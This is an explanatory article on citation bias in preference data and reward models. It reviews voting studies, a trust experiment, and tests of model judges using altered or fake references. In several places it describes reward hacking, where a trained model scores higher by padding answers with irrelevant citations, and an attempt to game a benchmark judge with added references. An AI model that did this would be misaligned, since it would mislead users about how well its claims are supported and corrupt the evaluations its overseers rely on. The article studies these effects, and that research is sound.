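# Citation bias in preference data for reward models

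## How answers with citations become training data

Citation bias in preference data is the tendency of judges to choose between two answers based on how their citations look, such as how many there are or how scholarly they seem, when the citations make neither answer better supported. Developers collect many such judgements to train language models, so the models can learn the judges' bias.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Post-training then shapes how it answers, through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Much of post-training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question and a label that marks the better one. The label comes from either a person who compares the answers, called an annotator, or a language model that does the same, called a model judge.

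Suppose someone asks whether coffee lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes and gets two answers that make the same four claims in the same words. Answer A has one citation per claim, and each leads to a page that supports the claim. Answer B has the same four citations plus five more, which lead to pages about topics such as roasting methods and bean prices. The extra citations add no support, but a reader who doesn't open the links sees only that B has nine sources and A has four.

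When an annotator picks B, the dataset records the question, both answers and the choice, but not the reason for it. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that the reason for a preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who had it. The developer then trains a reward model on this pair and many others. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single score, and training raises the score for answers that win comparisons. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned to raise the score for every citation, the language model can score higher by adding citations, including irrelevant ones, which are much easier to find than additional relevant ones.

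Researchers used this sequence in 2019 and 2020 to train models that summarize a text or continue it in a given style. OpenAI then applied it to a much broader range of requests with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers at a time to rank. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so their 33,000 prompts produced many times more pairs than prompts. Labels now usually come from annotators, a prompted language model or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert describes post-training pipelines that train several specialist models and then merge them, and notes that laboratories' methods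 differ widely. Pairs whose answers carry citations are now also available in large numbers, for instance from Search Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two answers based on web searches, and from SciArena, where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions.

### From labels to scores

The usual link between a label and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, and divides top and bottom by the numerator, the expression becomes

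P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels as likely as possible. For each pair it tries to lower the loss

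loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Before training, the coffee answers might score the same. The model then gives B a 50% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If training raises B's score to 0.4 above A's, the chance rises to 60% and the loss falls to 0.51. Because the two texts differ only in five citations, the gap in their scores can only come from those citations.

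A single pair has very little effect, and labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Random disagreement mostly cancels over thousands of pairs, but a bias that annotators share stays in the data. If, among otherwise equal pairs, 55 labels in 100 go to the answer with more citations, the loss is lowest when the reward model also gives that answer a 55% chance of being preferred, which requires a score gap of log(55/45), or 0.20, in its favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies agreement with the user's opinions, argues that a systematic bias in a reward learned from preferences comes from the labels, and that later optimization can amplify the bias but does not create it.

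The score from a standard reward model is a poor measure of citation support (whether the cited source backs the claim) for two reasons. First, the model returns a single number for the whole answer, which combines correctness, tone, length and citations, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Second, its input contains the question and the answer, including any citation marks, but not the cited pages unless the developer adds them to the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model a proxy trained from comparisons and warns against reading its score as an absolute measure of quality. It adds that using the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that human values really are a single number.

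Researchers who want to know how far labels go along with citations use a variant of the same formula, in which the citations get a term of their own:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here s(A) is usually a single strength for the language model that wrote answer A, estimated over all its contests, whereas a reward model would compute a separate score for each text. Each z is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as citation count, and each γ is that feature's coefficient. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, used this form to separate the effect of length and formatting from model strength on a public leaderboard. They divided each length difference by the combined length of the two answers, because 20 extra words matter more when the other answer has 20 words than when it has 500. The same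 calculation gives the coffee pair a citation difference of (9 − 4) / (9 + 4), or 0.38, in B's favour. Answers with 40 and 35 citations would differ by only 0.07.

A coefficient gives the change in the log odds of winning when the feature difference grows by one unit and everything else in the formula stays the same. Because log odds are hard to picture, Hou and colleagues convert their results into a win-rate change. This is the change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of winning when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation, which is roughly a typical gap between two answers in that dataset. A coefficient of 0.2 per standard deviation raises a 50% chance of winning to 55%, but it adds less than two points to a 90% chance. The published figure is an average over the comparisons in the data. Hou and colleagues compute it with a mixed-effects regression, which lets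 the effect differ between, for example, fields of science.

All such coefficients describe association. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better, so the coefficient for length partly reflects quality that the formula leaves out. The coefficient for citations can have the same problem, because an answer with more citations may also have come from a more thorough search.

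### The features of a citation

"More citations" can mean several things, and an annotator may respond to one and ignore another. The table sorts eight features by what a judge has to look at to assess them.

| Feature | What it measures | Where a judge finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether the answer cites anything | In the answer |
| Count | Number of citations, repeats included | In the answer |
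| Diversity | How evenly the citations spread over different sources | In the answer |
| Age | How old the cited sources are | In the dates shown |
| Type of source | Journal, newspaper, encyclopedia, forum and so on | In the name or web address |
| Format | How the marks and links look on the page | In the answer |
| Match | Whether inline marks and reference list correspond | In the answer and its list |
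| Support | Whether the source backs the claim | On the cited page |

Some of these features need a definition before anyone can count them. For age, Hou and colleagues average the logarithm of the years between publication and 2026 across citations, because four-fifths of the citations in their SciArena data date from after 2019 and a few old papers would otherwise dominate the mean. For match, they count inline marks with no entry in the reference list and entries with no inline mark. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts sources into types by web domain. Format is the only feature that a website can vary without changing the answer. Arena, the organisation that runs Search Arena, did this from the start, showing some answers in their provider's own citation style and others in a common style.

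Diversity takes a little arithmetic. The measure is Shannon entropy, in bits:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Answer A cites four sources once each, so every share is 1/4 and the diversity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Answer B depends on where its five irrelevant citations point. If they lead to five different pages, B has nine sources with a share of 1/9 each, and its diversity is log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits. If all five lead to the same page about roasting, that page has a share of 5/9 and the other four have 1/9 each:

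diversity = (5/9) × log₂(9/5) + 4 × (1/9) × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.47 + 1.41 = 1.88 bits.

B has more than twice as many citations as A in both versions, but its diversity is higher than A's in one and slightly lower in the other. An annotator who likes variety and dislikes clutter could favor or reject B without checking any links. The number of supported claims is four in every case.

Support is the last row of the table and the only one that requires opening the source, which takes time. To measure it, Miroyan and colleagues fetched more than 20,000 web documents for 780 conversations and had a language model decide whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Because of the cost, and because many pages are hard to copy automatically, they did this for only a sample of a dataset with more than 12,000 votes. Volunteers who compare two answers on a website are unlikely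 to check sources this thoroughly. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes data from a similar voting site run by the French government, says that some users may not even read both answers carefully before they vote.

Model judges can have less information than human annotators. In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, the human annotators had access to the cited sources and the model judges did not, although the prompt told the judges to assess the "appropriate use of citations" and to reply with a single letter. Such a judge can notice a garbled reference list or an implausible title, but it cannot check whether page seven of a source contains the figure cited in the third paragraph. Hou and colleagues also observe that many protocols for human labelling do not spell out the criteria, so the reward model is expected to learn them from the labels.

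### When a preference for citations is a bias

Citations are useful because they let readers check claims, and a question about a disputed treatment may well need more sources than a question about a date. An annotator who prefers four supported citations to none is rewarding what the developer presumably wants. A preference for B would also be easy to defend if its five extra citations had led to five independent studies of coffee and diabetes.

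Citation bias, as the term is used here, is a tendency of labels or scores to change with a citation feature when support and content are held equal. It can run in either direction. An annotator may rate an answer higher for citations that support nothing, or lower because well-supported citations clutter the page. *One Bias After Another* (2026) treats length the same way. It used a model to make correct answers to school mathematics problems wordier. Its standard was that length should not affect the reward once correctness is fixed, not that reward models should ignore length everywhere.

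A reward model trained on labels that mix the two preferences will tend to learn whichever feature is easier to detect. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, suggest that models come to favour jargon this way because it happens to accompany good answers in the training data. But removing every trace of the feature doesn't solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods that weakened the link between reward and length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. A developer who penalized all citations would risk similar failures on questions that need them.

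A citation's value depends on the page it points to, so a user can prefer an answer for its citations without that answer being better for them. Miroyan and colleagues treat the winning answer as the one that suits the user better, not as the correct one, and *compar:IA* attributes many known biases to ordinary human judgement rather than to mistakes in labelling. For tone or layout, it seems fair to treat the preferred answer as better, because people get what they like by looking at it. But someone who picks B for its nine sources believes that nine pages back the answer, when five of them do not. That person would probably not count those five in B's favour after opening them.

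A positive coefficient on citation count is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself, because answers with more citations may also have more citations that support their claims. To establish the bias, researchers need to measure support as well as count, or compare two versions of an answer that differ only in their citations, like the two coffee answers.

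## Which citation features sway human annotators

Miroyan and colleagues measured both the number of citations in Search Arena answers and whether those citations supported the claims they were attached to. Voters hardly favored citations that supported a claim over those that didn't. Researchers who vote on scientific answers seem to behave differently, and the evidence from the two groups conflicts on whether more citations help an answer at all.

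### Visitors to a search site

Search Arena collected 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models between 18 March and 8 May 2025. Visitors typed their own question, read two anonymous answers with clickable citations, and picked one, declared a tie or rejected both. The votes are noisy. Excluding ties, three experts who judged 100 of these pairs agreed with the visitor 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, since only the visitor knows why they asked the question.

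Annotators tended to prefer answers with more citations. The coefficient on citation count is 0.209, so a one-unit lead in the normalized difference raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 55.2%. The effect was largest for requests that call for analysis. For practical guidance, such as help with debugging, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

To measure whether citations supported the claims beside them, Miroyan and colleagues used the 780 conversations whose cited pages they had fetched, about 100 for each of eight kinds of request. A Gemini model split each answer into separate claims, paired every claim with the web address cited next to it, and labelled the pair as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Human experts validated a subset of the labels. The coffee answer with nine citations would have four supporting pairs and five irrelevant ones. The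 researchers then counted each type of label in each answer and added the three counts to the Bradley-Terry model.

Annotators favored answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and favored those with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.27). When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead in supporting citations raises an answer's chance of being preferred to about 57.2%, and the same lead in irrelevant citations raises it to about 56.7%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. If annotators had routinely checked the sources, the gap between supporting and irrelevant citations would probably have been much wider than half a percentage point.

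Longer answers also won more often on Search Arena, with a coefficient of 0.334, and they usually make more claims, so they contain more claim-citation pairs of every kind. The description of the citation fit mentions no term for length, so both coefficients may partly reflect a preference for long answers, which would help explain why they are so similar. But this wouldn't make the voters look more careful, because people who like long answers can still mark down the ones with irrelevant sources.

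The label "irrelevant" also covers some mild failures. When Miroyan and colleagues read such cases, they found invented connections, but also loosely related sources and claims that went slightly beyond the page's content. A visitor who opened a page of the last kind could reasonably feel satisfied. The null result for contradicting citations is even weaker evidence. If contradictions are rare, 780 conversations may contain too few of them to detect a penalty, so we can't conclude that voters are indifferent to them.

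The type of site cited also made a small difference. With citation count held constant, the coefficients are positive for technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), blogs and community platforms such as Substack (0.061) and social media (0.057), and negative for Wikipedia (−0.071). In an otherwise even pair, technical sites raise an answer's chance of winning to 51.8%, and Wikipedia lowers it to 48.2%. Voters may have been reacting to how poorly the Wikipedia citations fit the question rather than to Wikipedia's name. Miroyan and colleagues found that some rejected answers cited long, general Wikipedia articles that barely touched the question, and others cited Wikipedia on questions that needed current information. In one case, the losing answer cited Wikipedia on a sports story and the winner cited a news outlet's sports pages. Source type is partly a proxy for how well the source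 fits the question, which voters are right to care about.

All of these coefficients are correlations. The site randomized only the citation format, which made no significant difference to the votes.

### Researchers judging answers based on papers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for scientific questions. The 102 researchers who cast its initial votes had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training. For every question, the site retrieves passages from papers, ranks them and gives the top 30 to two models, which each write an answer with citations. Another language model then removes differences in formatting. Ai2, a research institute that took part in the project, reported over 13,000 votes from the first four months, and the total had reached 20,832 by January 2026.

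Agreement was higher on SciArena than on Search Arena. A second expert from a closely related background made the same choice in 82% of cases, and annotators who saw a pair again after at least two weeks repeated their own choice in 94%. Later votes from the wider research community look somewhat less reliable. The SciArena team felt able to assess 133 of them and judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong.

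Zhao and colleagues did their own analysis of how citations relate to these votes. The coefficient for citation count is only 0.039, which raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even pair from 50% to 51.0%. They also had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, sort citations into those that support the answer and those that are irrelevant or contradict it. Supporting citations have a coefficient of 0.155, which raises the chance to 53.9%, while irrelevant or contradicting citations have a coefficient of −0.154, which lowers it to 46.2%. The researchers who voted therefore seem to have penalized answers for a kind of citation that Search Arena's visitors rewarded.

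Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. They may be right, but the correlation doesn't show that annotators checked the citations. An answer that misuses papers probably contains other mistakes, which a specialist could notice without opening the sources. The analysis also groups irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so the whole penalty could come from the contradicting ones.

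Hou and colleagues ran a different regression on 12,249 pairs from SciArena, leaving out ties, pairs in which the annotator rejected both answers, and pairs in which either answer had no citations. The only other suitable dataset they found, *ResearchQA*, was much smaller. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) generated its questions from survey articles and asked 31 annotators, nearly all PhD students, to compare answers in their own fields. About half worked on natural language processing. Two systems, built on GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched arXiv for papers in the same way, but each used its own provider's model to pick passages, so the two answers to a question may rest on different text. Annotators agreed with each other 84% of the time. Hou and colleagues could use 169 pairs in which annotators had a clear preference.

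The table gives the win-rate changes for human annotators, with 95% intervals in brackets. Unique content is the share of an answer that the other answer doesn't cover, measured by automatic text comparison.

| Feature | SciArena (12,249 pairs) | ResearchQA (169 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Citation count | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
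| Citation age | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) | no dates shown |
| Mismatched references | not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Answer length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Unique content | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

In both datasets, annotators favoured answers with more diverse citations and, with diversity held equal, answers with fewer citations. The intervals for the diversity effect in SciArena and the count effect in ResearchQA only just exclude zero, while the other two effects are much clearer. Because a standard deviation is a different amount in each dataset and the intervals are very wide, we can't conclude from the larger ResearchQA figures that its annotators cared more about citations.

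ResearchQA also compares the same two models in every pair, and its regression has no term for which model wrote an answer. If the Gemini system happened to cite more varied sources, and annotators liked its answers because they were clearer, some of that preference would show up in the regression as an effect of source diversity. SciArena has less of this problem because its pairs come from 23 models and its regression allows for differences between them.

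The drop of 10.1 points for mismatched references is easy to defend, because readers can't check a citation that has no entry in the reference list, and the model may have invented the source. Annotators can also spot the mismatch by comparing the text with the list, without opening any sources. Publication dates had no reliable effect. Length had the largest effect in ResearchQA but no clear effect in SciArena. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in annotators, procedures and answers explain this, but leave the question to later work.

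These results are also correlations, and the regression doesn't measure whether the citations support the claims they accompany. The extra citations in a losing SciArena answer may not support its claims, which would give annotators a good reason to dislike them. The penalty for a higher citation count can't be called citation bias until someone has ruled that out.

### Why more citations help in one study and hurt in another

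Two analyses of SciArena data disagree about how the number of citations affects votes. Zhao and colleagues report a small positive coefficient, while Hou and colleagues report a loss of 3.5 points. The larger sample includes later votes and more models, but the annotators, papers and retrieval system mostly overlap, so differences between the regressions probably account for much of the disagreement. Experts may be harder to impress than website visitors, but that is unlikely to explain conflicting results from mostly the same annotators.

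Diversity is the most likely reason. Hou and colleagues put it in the same regression as count, whereas Zhao and colleagues set out to analyse count, attribution and length. If an answer has 8 citations to 8 different sources, each source has a share of 1/8, and the diversity is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the answer cites each of those sources twice, it has 16 citations, but each source's share is still 1/8 and the diversity is still 3 bits. Sixteen citations to 16 different sources would give 4 bits.

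A higher count at the same diversity therefore means more repetition. The 3.5-point penalty seems to reflect annotators' dislike of answers that keep citing the same papers, and is only weak evidence of how they judge answers that cite many papers. This is an inference from the formula, because Hou and colleagues don't measure repetition separately. They checked that their predictors overlap only moderately, which makes it less likely that the opposite signs result from including two nearly identical variables.

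When an answer adds a new source, citation count and diversity usually rise together. If each rose by one standard deviation, the two estimates would add up to a loss of 1.7 points in SciArena and a gain of 5.2 in ResearchQA. The uncertainty is large, and a real answer wouldn't change both features by exactly that much. But "annotators prefer fewer citations" is too broad a summary, because the combined estimates have opposite signs in the two datasets.

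Citing the same source repeatedly can be reasonable. A writer who takes four claims from one review article should arguably cite it four times, so readers can see where each one comes from. If annotators reject such answers as cluttered, a model trained on their labels might learn to leave some claims uncited.

Search Arena's positive coefficient has a different weakness, which is that it may not be adjusted for length. Miroyan and colleagues describe adding the difference in citation count to the Bradley-Terry model and mention no length term in that fit. They also ran a fit with length, count and source types together, but report only the adjusted model scores from it. A rough calculation can assume that the coefficients of 0.209 for count and 0.334 for length come from separate fits and are both per standard deviation. If an answer's lead in citations has a correlation of 0.3 with its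 lead in length, the count coefficient would then fall to about 0.12 once length is held equal. With a correlation of 0.63, it would fall to zero. So visitors may like citations for their own sake, or they may mostly like long answers, which tend to have more citations.

How the answers get their sources also matters. On SciArena, both models receive the same 30 passages, so an answer with more citations has not benefited from a better search. On Search Arena, each system runs its own web search. Perplexity's sonar-pro won 57.6% of its contests at the normal search setting and 63.9% when set to retrieve more material, and it also cited more sources when it retrieved more. The strength term for each model accounts for such average differences, but not for a search that goes unusually well on one question and makes the answer both better and more heavily cited.

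Differences in length, diversity and retrieval could plausibly explain the conflict over count. They do less to explain why irrelevant citations help on Search Arena while irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt on SciArena. Expertise may matter here after all, because SciArena shows citations by author and year, and a specialist will often recognize a paper from that and know whether it is relevant to the claim. A visitor to Search Arena who sees a link to an unfamiliar web page has to open it to check. But the two sites differ in both their annotators and their sources, so researchers can't tell which matters more without having the same people judge both kinds of answer.

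### A randomized experiment on trust

In all of these votes the models decided what to cite, so answers with different citations usually differed in other ways too. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) assigned the citations themselves in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and invited each to ask ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the study's website cut to at most three sentences. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

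Participants were randomly assigned to see zero, one or five citations throughout, and to see either relevant or random ones. The website found relevant citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, while the random ones came from earlier participants' questions. Citations appeared only as bracketed numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see its web address. The answer's wording did not depend on the citations, so the design is close to a comparison of counterfactual pairs, although each person saw only one version.

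Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increases from none to one and from none to five are statistically significant, but the difference between one and five is not. For these short answers, the presence of citations seems to have mattered, but not their number. Hou and colleagues could not have seen this effect because every answer in their SciArena sample has at least one citation. If some Search Arena answers had no citations, the coefficient for citation count there may partly reflect the effect.

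Ding and colleagues also used a regression that controls for participants' demographics. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations (standard error 0.09). Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones (standard error 0.09) and only 0.13 points higher than no citations. Ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points. Assuming the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random rating of an answer with relevant citations would be higher than a random rating of one without citations about 55% of the time, which is a small effect, similar in size to the ones on Search Arena.

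According to the abstract, the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but the evidence for this is weak. The regression doesn't test the gap of 0.13 against zero, and the gap is barely larger than the standard errors of the two estimates behind it, so it could easily be due to chance. Those errors are probably too small, because the published analysis treats all 3,040 ratings as independent even though each participant gave about ten. The experiment does give decent causal evidence that relevant citations raise trust in an unchanged answer.

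The experiment by Ding and colleagues is limited as evidence about preference data in two ways. Participants rated one answer at a time, and someone who trusts an answer slightly more may not choose it over another. The relevant citations were only search results for the answer's text, and Ding and colleagues don't report checking whether the pages supported it. The answers came from a 2024 model, which probably matters less because the experiment was about how people react to citations.

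The website also recorded whether participants looked at citations by moving the mouse over them. They looked at one or more in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. Of the 101 participants shown five citations, 59 looked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 shown one. People who looked tended to report lower trust. This is only a correlation, because participants chose whether to look. Seeing a poor source may reduce trust, but people who already doubt an answer may also be more likely to check it, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result.

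Answers averaged 7.55 when participants had looked at their random citations, which is not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. So any benefit from random citations seems to disappear when people look at them, though this comparison uses only part of the 193 answers. Finding a random citation didn't noticeably lower a participant's trust in later answers. Moving the mouse over a citation number revealed only a web address, so looking at a citation doesn't mean that a participant read the source.

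## Which citation features sway model judges

Ding and colleagues' participants could check their citations but rarely did. The model judges that Hou and colleagues tested could not check citations, so they had to rely on how the citations looked and on whatever they retained from training about well-known papers.

Hou and colleagues gave four open-weight models the same SciArena and ResearchQA pairs that human annotators had labelled. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B are general-purpose models. Skywork-Critic 70B was trained to compare answers, and Hou and colleagues chose it because it ranked first on a test of reward models for answers based on retrieved documents. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, which gave 24,498 judgments on SciArena and 338 on ResearchQA. They analysed these judgments with the same kind of regression they used for human votes, adding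 a term for order.

The table gives win-rate changes in percentage points. Brackets mark estimates whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Dataset and feature | Humans | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena: citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| SciArena: citation count | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| SciArena: citation age | (+0.7) | (−0.4) | (−0.4) | (−0.5) | (−0.6) |
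| SciArena: answer length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| SciArena: unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
| ResearchQA: citation diversity | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | (+4.4) | (+0.3) |
| ResearchQA: citation count | −6.5 | (+0.7) | (+1.5) | (−0.7) | (−2.3) |
| ResearchQA: mismatched references | −10.1 | (+0.1) | (−2.3) | (+0.4) | (+1.2) |
| ResearchQA: answer length | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | (+2.0) |
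| ResearchQA: unique content | (−0.2) | (+1.1) | (+2.8) | +7.2 | (+0.7) |

On SciArena, all four judges favored answers with more diverse citations, and the effect was about three to four times as large as for human annotators. Some of that gap may arise because human votes are noisy, which shrinks the apparent effect of every feature relative to a more consistent judge. The judges' responses to unique content were also two to four times the human figure. If we divide each judge's diversity effect by its content effect, Gemma (0.38) and Qwen (0.34) are close to the human annotators (0.42), while Llama (0.66) and Skywork (0.77) are well above them. These ratios are only a rough guide because the human figures are uncertain, but they weaken the evidence that model judges weight diversity more heavily than people do.

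The judges disagree much more about citation count than about diversity. With diversity held equal, a lead of one standard deviation in count lowers an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork and 2.1 with Llama, and has no measurable effect with Gemma or Qwen. An answer with extra sources usually leads in both features. A lead of one standard deviation in each would together raise its chance of winning by 5.4 points with Llama, 6.6 with Gemma and 5.7 with Qwen, but lower it by 5.8 with Skywork. The choice of judge could therefore determine whether a dataset favors or penalizes extra sources.

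Skywork is based on Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the Llama judge. Yet Llama strongly favored longer answers and barely reacted to citation count, while Skywork did the reverse. Skywork's training as a judge is the likely explanation, although the two also start from different Llama versions.

On ResearchQA, only Llama and Gemma reliably favored diverse citations, and no judge reliably penalized a high count. None of the judges reliably penalized mismatched references, although human annotators did. The prompt contained both the text and the reference list, so lack of access to the sources can't explain this. Gemma may penalize mismatches somewhat, as the human annotators did, since its interval reaches down to −6.0 and overlaps theirs. The other three judges differ fairly clearly from the human annotators.

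The intervals for the judges are probably too narrow. None of the published formulas has a term for the individual pair, so they count two judgments of the same pair as independent evidence. If the second judgment always repeated the first, the correct intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide. The clear diversity effects in the table would still be clear at that width, but Qwen's preferences for length and unique content on ResearchQA would not.

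### Damaging the reference list

All the estimates in the table are correlations. Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on ResearchQA in which they damaged the reference list of one randomly chosen answer in each pair and left its text and citation numbers alone. They made four kinds of change, each in a separate run:

- They replaced every publication year with a future year.
- They replaced every publication year with a random, incorrect past year.
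- They shuffled the words within each title.
- They swapped the web addresses among the references, so that titles no longer matched their links.

Each of the first three changes lowered all four judges' preference for the damaged answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the links lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma and Skywork. The swap test covers 126 of the 169 pairs because it needs at least two references.

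Only the reference list changed, so it must have caused these drops. It is much less clear that the judges check whether the references are valid, mainly because all four penalized wrong past years more heavily than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. A judge that checked validity should penalize future years at least as heavily, because a future year is obviously wrong, while recognizing a wrong past year requires the paper's actual publication date or a clue elsewhere in the reference.

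The judges may still have been checking. The prompt doesn't give today's date, and a language model can't infer it from the answers alone, so it may not rule out a year shortly after its training data ends. The judges may also have learned the real dates of some papers in training. And if the links lead to arXiv, where both ResearchQA systems searched for papers, the web addresses contain the year and month of posting, which would expose a wrong year. But Hou and colleagues describe ResearchQA citations as having no dates, so it's unclear which years the first two changes replaced and how much information a judge had for checking the new ones.

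The result for swapped links suggests that the judges were not responding to whether the citations were valid. Swapping links is arguably the worst of the four changes for a reader who clicks, because the links now lead to the wrong papers. Yet it hurt the answer least, and it leaves the list looking normal. Shuffling the titles, which visibly garbles them, hurt the answer much more.

The changes were also large enough to alter labels. Hou and colleagues looked at answers that had won in both orders before the citations were altered. After the titles were garbled, the judge switched to the other answer in at least one order for 36% to 46% of these pairs, depending on the judge. With wrong past years, it switched for 37% to 67%. A harmless edit, such as reordering the references, would have been a useful baseline, because some of these pairs were presumably close and any edit might have tipped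 them.

### The 2024 dispute over fake references

Researchers were adding references to answers by 2024, and their early results seemed to conflict. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, examined several biases in human and model judges, including authority bias, the tendency to trust a claim because it appears to come from an authority. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Justice or Prejudice?* that this work had shown fabricated citations could make model judges less accurate.

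Ye and colleagues then compared three kinds of fake authority: a book reference, a quotation from a famous person and a web address. They took 150 questions with pairs of answers from public preference datasets, which cover subjects from code to role-play, and had GPT-4 Turbo invent the fakes to insert into an answer. They measured how often a judge made the same choice before and after the insertion. Because the judges ran with some randomness, their choices could also vary when the answers were unchanged, so they measured how often a judge repeated its choice in that case too. The table gives the percentage of choices that stayed the same.

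| Judge | No change to the answers | Fake book | Fake quotation | Fake web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.6 | 62.8 | 66.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 80.0 | 74.7 | 81.3 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 80.5 |

The first column is an important baseline because judges change some of their choices even when judging the same answers again. GPT-4 Turbo changed about 16% of its choices when a fake book was added, compared with about 14% without one. GPT-4o changed 20% with a fake book and 7.5% without one. ChatGPT was by far the most affected, with 28 more changes per 100 choices than its baseline. The comparison is rough because the baseline comes from a larger set of 439 pairs, and the fake-book figures, which come from 150 pairs, each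 have a standard error of about three points.

Web addresses had the smallest effect on every judge, possibly because they are short and familiar, as Ye and colleagues suggest. This makes the study harder to apply to search-based answers, where most citations are links.

A bigger problem is that these percentages don't show which way the judge switched. A judge that switches to the answer with the fake book and a judge that switches away from it both count as less robust. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which the judge openly favored an answer for having citations, even though they were fake, so at least some switches were toward the answer with the fake citation, as one would expect. The table alone doesn't show how many were.

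Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked whether a developer could exploit the bias to raise a model's score. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge, in this case GPT-4o mini, compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Their first, crude method was to sort the questions into 11 broad fields, such as web development or cybersecurity, collect real references for each field, and add them to the end of every answer in that field. The references suited the general topic but often had little to do with the answer, much like the five extra citations in coffee answer B.

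For the second, more careful method, Feuer and colleagues collected GPT-4's own answers to the questions, chose five to seven references that fit those answers, and spread them through the text in a standard academic format. They hoped the judge would be less likely to treat the references as irrelevant if they were close to what GPT-4 would have written.

Both methods backfired, lowering the score by 49% and 48% respectively. In many cases, the judge's stated reason for marking the answer down was that the citations were "unnecessary". For comparison, changing one important fact in every answer lowered another model's score by only 13%.

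These percentages probably exaggerate the damage, because they are relative losses and the model tested, a Llama 3 8B trained on the public Tulu 2 instruction dataset, seems to have been weak. In another table in the paper, what appears to be the same kind of model scores 4.3 on this benchmark. If it started near that level here, losing half would mean losing about two points. Adding references still failed to raise the score, but the result is weaker evidence of a strong aversion to citations than "49%" suggests.

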